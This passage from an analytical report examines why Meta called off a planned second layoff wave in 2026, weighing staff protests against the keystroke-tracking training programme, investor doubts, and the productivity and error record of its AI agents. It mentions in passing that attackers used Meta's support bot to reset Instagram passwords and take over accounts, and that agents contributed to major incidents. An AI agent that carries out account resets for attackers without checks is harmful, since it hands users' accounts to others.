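| Not public | Pulse survey of employees | Staff revolt |
| Not public | Internal posts about the rise in major incidents | Errors |
| Not public, but before the decision according to Reuters | Internal data on weak productivity gains; investors' questions | Productivity; investors |

The Instagram takeovers are the clearest example of a problem that came to light after the decision. Meta says attackers had been using the support bot since 17 April, but that it discovered this 12 days after the decision. If that is true, nobody at the meeting on 19 May could have had the takeovers in mind.

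Andrew Bosworth wrote his post in June, so Zuckerberg cannot have read it before making the decision in May. But the post compared Meta's output with that of a year earlier, and much of the work it counted probably dated from before the decision. Bosworth was also in charge of the AI transformation, so he may have seen similar numbers in the spring and passed them on, though it is not known whether he did.

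At a town hall meeting in July, Zuckerberg told employees that agents had not "really accelerated in the way that we expected" over "at least the last four months". By his account, then, the slow period had begun by March, well before he halted the planning. But he was speaking with hindsight, and someone who hopes for a breakthrough can easily mistake two slow months for a temporary delay until four months make the pattern hard to ignore.

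People Matters overlooks these dates. It says the decision followed growing evidence of weak results from AI, then lists the code figures from June, the undated incident figures and the remarks from July.

The takeovers and Bosworth's post came later, but they may help to explain why the plan did not return over the summer. They would have made it harder for an executive to argue for reviving the November wave.

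### The staff revolt

The revolt began with a leak on 13 March, when Paul, Horwitz and Seetharaman (2026) reported that Meta was planning layoffs that could affect 20% or more of the company. They also reported that top executives had told other senior leaders to start planning staff cuts. Meta did not confirm layoffs to its employees until 23 April, almost six weeks later.

Meanwhile, the company's leaders largely avoided the subject with ordinary employees. According to Politis's summary of the Reuters investigation, a talking-points document instructed senior managers to prepare people for jobs that would "evolve" because of AI. Many employees replied to executives' posts with pictures of elephants, a reference to the elephant in the room, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Meta reassigning 7,000 workers to AI roles amid layoffs*.

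A second leak followed on 17 April, when Reuters' *Meta targets May 20 for first wave of layoffs* (2026) gave the date of the first wave and said that Meta planned more cuts in the second half of the year. From then on, employees had reason to fear that even if they kept their jobs in May, they would lose them a few months later. Meta later confirmed the 10% cut in a memo and said it would also leave 6,000 open positions unfilled, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Tells Staff It Will Cut 10% of Jobs* (2026). Employees who spoke to Platformer that week described widespread rumours of much larger cuts to come.

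#### The Model Capability Initiative

In the same week, employees were arguing with Bosworth about the Model Capability Initiative (MCI), a programme that recorded US staff to produce training data for agents. Its software captured clicks, keystrokes, mouse movements and occasional screenshots.

Employees asked how Meta would keep users' personal information, or their own medical and financial details, out of the training data. The software could also record employees' activity in Gmail, and Bosworth advised anyone with concerns not to check personal email on a work computer. When another employee asked how to opt out, he replied that nobody could on a Meta-provided laptop. Platformer notes that European privacy and labour law kept the programme out of Europe. Meta said it had safeguards for sensitive content and would not use the data in performance reviews.

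The timing made the programme look worse than it might have a year earlier. A designer who moves a button or adjusts a menu is giving an agent an example of how to do the designer's job. If the designer has just read that Meta will lay off 8,000 people, and perhaps more in the autumn, it is natural to suspect a connection. Bosworth's April memo about agents doing most of the work did little to ease that suspicion.

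On 12 May, employees left flyers in meeting rooms, on vending machines and on top of toilet paper dispensers at several US offices. Paul (2026), in *Meta employees launch protest against mouse-tracking tech at US offices*, quotes the flyers' opening question, "Don't want to work at the Employee Data Extraction Factory?" In the flyers, the employees asked people to sign an online petition against the mouse-tracking software and cited the National Labor Relations Act, which protects US workers who organise for better conditions. Paul calls the protest the most visible sign yet of a young labour movement at Meta, but does not say how many people had signed the petition.

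Some of Meta's British employees were meanwhile trying to form a union with United Tech and Allied Workers, a branch of the Communication Workers Union. Eleanor Payne, an organiser there, said that staff were "being forced to train the inefficient systems being positioned to replace them". A company can lay off staff even when the system replacing them is inefficient, because it expects the system to improve. If it doesn't, the remaining employees have to cope.

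Meta paused MCI in June. The pause came after the decision of 19 May, so it cannot have contributed to it.

#### The Pulse survey

The share of favourable answers in Pulse, Meta's half-yearly survey of staff mood, fell from 74% to 55%. If each answer represented one employee, about a quarter of those who had been favourable no longer were. The drop is the only published measure of how far discontent had spread beyond the people who wrote angry posts or handed out flyers.

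But none of the accounts gives a date for the survey. If Meta ran it in April or early May, Zuckerberg may have known the result when he met the executives. If Meta ran it in June, the result could not have influenced him, and the answers would also reflect the layoffs. The drop therefore confirms that morale was poor in the first half of 2026, but it doesn't show what he knew on 19 May.

Zuckerberg could have known that employees were unhappy without a survey, however. At an internal meeting in April, Meta's head of human resources, Janelle Gale, said that the coming layoffs had hurt morale, according to The American Bazaar. She told employees that the company was trying to make a "shitty" situation "the best version possible".

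#### Did the revolt change Zuckerberg's mind?

The revolt is a plausible cause because the decision answered one of the employees' main fears. Zuckerberg called off the November planning on the evening before the layoffs, in time to tell the remaining staff that he expected no more layoffs that year. The agents' performance is unlikely to have changed overnight, whereas employees were about to have their worst day in three years. This is only an inference from the timing. The executives may have met that evening to settle the final details of the layoffs, and the second wave may have come up because it was part of the same plan.

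Employees' anger alone may not have been enough to make Zuckerberg cancel the second wave. The flyers of 12 May were about the tracking software, but Meta kept it running until June. Engineers whom Meta had moved to AI training work also had to wait for permission to return. If Zuckerberg was giving in to the protests, he gave in on future layoffs before addressing the most visible grievance.

Zuckerberg had also gone ahead with a second round of layoffs before, even though the first had probably hurt morale. Meta laid off 11,000 people in November 2022 and announced another 10,000 job cuts about four months later. But Reuters points out that Meta's share price was collapsing then, while in 2026 the company was financially comfortable. That made it easier to give up a second round that would anger the staff again.

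### Investors' doubts

Of the three circumstances Reuters mentions, the investors' doubts have the least published evidence. Neither the opening account of the decision in *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* nor the summaries of the investigation name an investor or say when investors raised their questions. The doubts were fairly clearly about spending on AI infrastructure. In April, Meta expected to spend up to $135 billion on it in 2026, and by August it was planning to spend at least $130 billion. Analysts expected this to use up all the cash from Meta's operations that year, according to estimates from the financial data company LSEG that Politis cites.

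Such doubts are a less obvious reason for Zuckerberg to cancel layoffs. Paul and colleagues reported in March that the planned cuts were partly meant to offset the cost of AI, and Bloomberg gave the same reason for the first wave. An investor who thinks Meta spends too much would normally want it to save more, so this concern was a reason to go ahead with the layoffs in November.

The savings would have done little to reassure investors worried about AI spending, though. If the second wave had brought the total to 25% of the workforce, as one human-resources executive projected, Meta would have cut about 11,000 more jobs. If each of those employees cost the company $400,000 a year, an invented but plausible figure, it would have saved about $4.4 billion a year, just over 3% of the $130 billion it planned to spend on AI.

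The doubts could have had the opposite effect if investors had stopped believing that AI would make Meta's employees more productive. Layoffs based on that belief might then have looked like a second bet on a technology that had yet to pay off. No published statement by an investor supports this reading.

Meta's share price showed little sign of an emergency. On 17 April, the shares were up 3.68% for the year, although below the previous summer's record, and the company's first-quarter revenue was $56.3 billion. Gergely Orosz argues that Meta was under no pressure to change so radically, and suspects that Zuckerberg feared a nimble startup might overtake Meta as Facebook had once overtaken Myspace.

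Meta's shares rose slightly after the memo of 20 May, according to Stocktwits' *META's Zuckerberg Says No More Layoffs This Year*. Investors learned of the promise on the day the layoffs began, so it is unclear whether either caused the rise. At least they did not punish the company for ruling out further savings from layoffs.

### Errors and missing productivity gains

The agents' errors and the disappointing productivity gains are different problems, and one can occur without the other. An agent might write 100 flawless changes to a tool nobody uses, which saves nobody any work. Another might finish two days of work in an hour but delete a database once a year. Many reports on Project OT nevertheless group the two problems together as proof that the AI did not work. People Matters, for example, lists the rise in major incidents among the signs that Meta was not getting the results it wanted.

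The two problems also have different consequences for a plan to cut staff. If agents save little work, the remaining employees cannot do what the larger team did, and the reason for the cuts disappears. If agents save a lot of work but make dangerous mistakes, the company can restrict their permissions, add checks and keep some more people to supervise them, and it might still need fewer people than before. A large number of errors can erase those savings, however, because engineers have to spend time on repairs.

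According to Meta's figures from June, user-facing changes had risen by 36%. If AI caused the whole increase, the number of employees stayed the same and such changes were a fair measure of their work, a team could have matched its old output with about 26% fewer people. To maintain that output after losing 60% of its staff, it would have needed an increase of 150%. By this rough measure, the gains were far too small for the most drastic scenarios but close to what the projected company-wide cut of 25% required. The layoffs and transfers of May had already taken about 20% of the workforce out of their old teams, which would have left little room for another wave.

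Nobody has reported that Meta's executives made such a calculation, and Bosworth had not yet posted the figures at the time of the decision. Reuters says only that internal data was already suggesting weak gains, and it has not published any number that it dates to the weeks before the decision.

The best evidence that the technology mattered comes from April, when the three people who told Reuters about the further cuts also said that executives might adjust their plans as AI capabilities developed. The size of the later cuts therefore depended on the technology before the staff revolt reached its height. If the agents had improved quickly that spring, Meta could have gone ahead or even cut more deeply. Zuckerberg later said they had not, and Meta cancelled the wave. This fits well with the technology having influenced the decision, though the sources in April could not have known what Zuckerberg's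 reasons would be in May.

The forum incident and the engineers' warnings about errors both came before the decision to drop the second wave. Meta rated the incident serious enough that senior managers had probably heard of it, but no source reports that anyone raised these problems with Zuckerberg as a reason to drop the wave.

Meta's next actions are also evidence against errors being the main cause. If Zuckerberg had considered the agents too dangerous to replace more people, he would have had reason to restrict the ones already in use. No report describes such a restriction in May. The support bot kept resetting Instagram passwords until the end of the month, and at least 11 units were working in pods by June. Meta may have tightened some permissions without announcing it, but there is no sign that it broadly reduced its use of agents.

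### Was the second wave only an exercise?

Meta describes Project OT as an exercise that was never meant to be carried out in full. In a statement that Arise TV quotes at length, the company says it asked some teams to study "the potential impact of redeployments, open role closures and cuts". On this account, Zuckerberg made a routine choice among options on 19 May rather than reversing a decision, so there is less to explain.

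According to the reporting, Meta had not worked out the size of the cuts when it dropped the second wave. Reuters' sources had also described the size as unsettled in April.

The wave itself is harder to describe as hypothetical, since the planning documents set it for November and three people had told Reuters in April that Meta was planning further layoffs. An exercise to estimate the effects of cuts would also have ended when the teams handed in their estimates, but Zuckerberg had to stop this planning while it was still going on.

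If Meta had not firmly committed to a second wave, it did not need a dramatic failure to call one off. Unhappy staff, slow progress with agents and comfortable finances might together have been enough, even if none would have been alone. The internal document that Reuters saw may contain the reason, but the published accounts cite it only as evidence that Meta called off the planning.

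## What did Meta drop, and what did it keep?

Meta dropped the second wave of restructuring, but it kept its small teams, agents and its plan to spend at least $130 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. Zuckerberg also remained confident in agents. On 2 July, he told employees to expect benefits within three to six months, or between October 2026 and early January 2027.

| Part of the plan | What Meta did with it |
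|---|---|
| November wave | Called off the planning on 19 May |
| Layoff of about 10% | Carried it out on 20 May |
| Recording of clicks and keystrokes | Paused it in June |
| Transfers to AI training work | Let some engineers return |
| Pods | Had them in at least 11 units by June |
| AI spending | Kept it, at $130 to 145 billion for 2026 |

### What "company-wide" leaves open

After the layoffs, Zuckerberg said he did "not expect other company-wide layoffs this year." That expectation applied only to company-wide layoffs and only until the end of the year, a little over seven months away. According to TechSpot, he added that Meta needed to give its employees more stability.

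The Next Web points out that the wording allows cuts in single teams and layoffs in 2027. It also allows the quieter methods in Project OT, such as closing open positions and pushing out people Meta considered poor performers. For example, if Meta laid off three members of a 15-person team, transferred two and did not replace one who resigned, the team would shrink by 40% without a company-wide layoff.

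Some reports overstated Zuckerberg's expectation that Meta would make no more layoffs in 2026. The headline of Gupta (2026), *Zuckerberg rules out more Meta layoffs in 2026*, presented it as a guarantee. Zuckerberg admitted in June that the overhaul had involved mistakes. He also promised more money for team-building and acknowledged concerns about how many people some managers now had to look after.

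The first known test of the wording came in France. In early November, La Lettre's *Meta France lance un plan de départs* (2026) reported that Meta's French subsidiary was completing a plan for about 100 of its 300 employees to leave. The plan is a *rupture conventionnelle collective*, in which a company and its employees' representatives agree on terms for voluntary departures. French law does not let the employer dismiss people to reach the agreed number, so about 100 is a maximum. Ficca (2026) writes "up to" in *Meta supprime un tiers de ses effectifs en France*.

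The headline *Meta licencie un tiers de ses emplois en France* (Erculisse, 2026) uses the French verb for laying people off, but the summary below it describes voluntary departures with generous payments. The difference matters for Zuckerberg's promise because a voluntary plan in one country is neither company-wide nor, strictly speaking, a layoff. The 100 people involved are about 0.1% of Meta's workforce, but losing a third of its staff would change the French office more than the May layoffs changed most of Meta.

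La Lettre connects the French plan with the 10% cut that Meta announced in April rather than with the wave once planned for November, although the plan became public that month. It could be a late part of the first wave, since job cuts in France usually take months of negotiation, or a separate decision. Neither explanation involves agents taking over the work of the people who leave, and nobody has reported that they will.

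Meta's plans for 2027 are unknown. According to Politis, Reuters could not determine in August what further restructuring the company had in mind. Zuckerberg has not given up the idea of a smaller company. In a 6,500-word essay on the future of AI, he predicted an abundance of jobs but wrote that "company sizes may shrink", as they had when technology companies succeeded industrial giants. At about the same time, Meta was advertising that it was betting on people. The two messages are compatible if the jobs are at other companies.

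### Engineers who went back

Meta let some engineers in Applied AI Engineering return to their old teams, but it has not said how many. Their return is the part of the reversal most likely to help with the agents' errors, because they know which old files still matter and can rejoin the on-call rota.

The offer to return excluded people who had been laid off or had resigned in the meantime, so how much it could help a team depends on how the team lost its people. By Gergely Orosz's figures, infrastructure and product teams lost two to three times as many engineers to AI training work as to layoffs. If every transferred engineer had returned, those teams would have recovered between two thirds and three quarters of their losses. The offer covered only "some" engineers, so the teams would recover less than that.

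Morale was also lower when the engineers returned. Executives tried to raise it with better office perks, according to Politis, but in September Gergely Orosz still described it as low and wrote that the culture had turned mercenary. An engineer who stays mainly for the money has less reason to write down what they know for colleagues or for the agents that depend on written knowledge.

### Pods and spending

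Meta kept the pods after cancelling the wave. They predate Project OT, so Meta could continue with them without the project. It described them to Reuters as teams testing different ways of becoming more agile, which could mean either a permanent structure or an experiment. The latest published count is from June, so some units may since have joined or changed back.

The spending is better documented. In its second-quarter results, Meta (2026) forecast capital expenditure of $130 to 145 billion for the year, including payments on some leases. By November, Erculisse gave the range as $135 to 145 billion, so Meta seems to have raised the lower end since the summer. In October, Gerut (2026) reported in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* that capital expenditure had almost doubled from a year earlier.

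In the same quarter, Meta's revenue rose 26% from a year earlier, but its costs rose 68%, or $20.9 billion, and its operating income fell 37%, according to its third-quarter results (Meta, 2026). Gerut attributes this partly to AI spending and partly to billions of dollars in legal settlements.

These results could make further layoffs at Meta in 2027 either more or less likely. Falling profits are a common reason for layoffs, but job cuts save little compared with the cost of AI. To pay for its data centres by cutting staff, Meta would need far deeper cuts than any it has made, and those are only practical if somebody or something else does the work.

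### Zuckerberg's forecast

Zuckerberg made his forecast at the same July town hall where he admitted to four months of disappointing progress with agents. Drawing on a recording that Reuters obtained, Dunham (2026) reports in *'He'd already lost before he started'* that Zuckerberg also conceded that the job cuts had not been as "clean" as intended and that the benefits of the new structure had not "come to fruition yet". Free Press Journal's *Mark Zuckerberg Admits Meta's AI Plans Fell Short Of Expectations* also reports the forecast of three to six months.

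The forecast is hard to check because he did not say, in the published passages, which benefits he meant or how large they would be. According to The Next Web, Bosworth told employees in August to stop citing gains from AI when asking for time off. Some employees apparently thought AI was already helping them get more done.

Two events in October fell within the forecast period. On 12 October, Meta introduced an AI model, Muse Wonder, and claimed state-of-the-art results on agent tasks. Nine days later, in a statement with Meta's financial results, Zuckerberg called it "our first frontier model". He added that the company's investments were "paying off" and that Meta was seeing "velocity across the board".

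Muse Wonder is evidence that Meta got better at building models. It doesn't show whether agents made Meta's own teams more productive, because a company can build a good model and still use it badly. Muse Wonder was also some way behind the best models. In November, the independent tester Artificial Analysis gave it 44 points on its Intelligence Index, compared with 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

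"Velocity" is more relevant to the question, since it suggests that teams were delivering faster. But Zuckerberg was addressing investors, gave no number for it and did not mention agents. Bosworth wrote his June post for employees and included figures. A new version of that post that included major incidents would be a much better test of the forecast, because it would show whether user-facing changes had begun to catch up with code changes.

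### Why faster agents may not mean a faster company

Outside measurements give a very different impression of the agents' progress. In November 2026, METR, which ran the experiments on developers' productivity, published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. It found that the length of task models can complete half the time doubles about every 3.6 months. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need. In March 2025, models could complete tasks of about an hour. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

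At that pace, the length would have more than doubled in the four months that disappointed Zuckerberg. He and METR could both be right, for several reasons.

He may have expected even more. If he planned for the length of tasks agents could handle to double every two months, he would have expected it to quadruple, and an increase to a little over twice the length would have disappointed him. Meta also wanted its engineers to use its own agents, while METR tests the best models from any company. If Meta's models lagged behind in the spring, as Muse Wonder still did in November, its engineers were not working with the agents that performed best in METR's tests.

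A 50% success rate is also much less useful to a company than it sounds. Suppose a task would take an engineer ten hours by hand, and checking an agent's attempt takes two. Because the engineer has to redo the task half the time, using the agent takes seven hours on average, a saving of three. If checking takes six hours, the average rises to 11, which is longer than doing the task without the agent. At a 90% success rate, the averages would be three and seven hours. So an agent that saves a lot of work for a team with quick, reliable tests can waste time for a team without them. These averages also assume that the engineer notices every mistake, but people at Meta missed some.

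Writing code is also only part of the work of releasing a feature. Suppose a feature needs 100 hours of work, 30 of them for writing code, and agents make the coding ten times as fast. The feature still needs 73 hours, so the same staff could release about 37% more features. If the agents became twice as fast again, the gain would rise only to 40%. The 30 hours are invented, so the closeness to Meta's 36% is a coincidence, but the example shows that a modest gain in features need not mean the agents are poor. Agents that can take on longer tasks might eventually do much of the other 70 hours of work too. That would allow a larger gain, though somebody would still have to decide which features are worth having.

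Stacey Harris, chief research officer at the research firm Sapient Insights Group, blames a lack of preparation. She told Dunham that Zuckerberg had forgotten how much agents depend on context, working with people and having someone audit what they do. In her firm's survey, 36% of organisations used AI in human resources or workforce processes, and about 15% of those had adopted it too early and then did considerably worse as businesses. The main difference, she said, was that they didn't have efficient processes to begin with, so "they just sped up really bad processes".

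Her evidence is a correlation from human-resources departments, where only 4% of organisations had full agents, so badly run companies may do worse with or without AI. Still, the idea fits the thin documentation and scarce automated tests that Orosz found at Meta in 2022.

### A large job that one engineer supervised

One person can supervise an enormous amount of work by agents if the task is the right kind. *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, published by Jarred Sumner in July 2026, describes how Anthropic's Claude ported Bun, software that runs JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines of Zig code, and the port took 11 days with one engineer supervising. Sumner created Bun and has an interest in Claude's reputation, because Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, but the size of the job is a matter of fact.

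The agents worked through almost 49,000 lines of the old code a day. Nobody can read that much carefully, so the engineers supervising them cannot have checked every line. A port can be checked in other ways, because the old program already defines the correct output. An engineer can run both versions on thousands of identical inputs and compare the results without reading any code. If the new version fails, users can stay with the old one until somebody fixes the problem.

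Much of the work at Meta lacks these advantages. A new Facebook feature has no earlier version to compare it with, so somebody has to decide what it should do. An agent that restarts servers or resets a password acts on systems people are using, so testing afterwards is too late. Unlike an agent porting software, the Instagram support bot would have needed a strict check before every action.

Even a successful port of one of Meta's internal systems would not have shown that the company could then run the system with fewer people, because someone still has to understand the new code when it fails.
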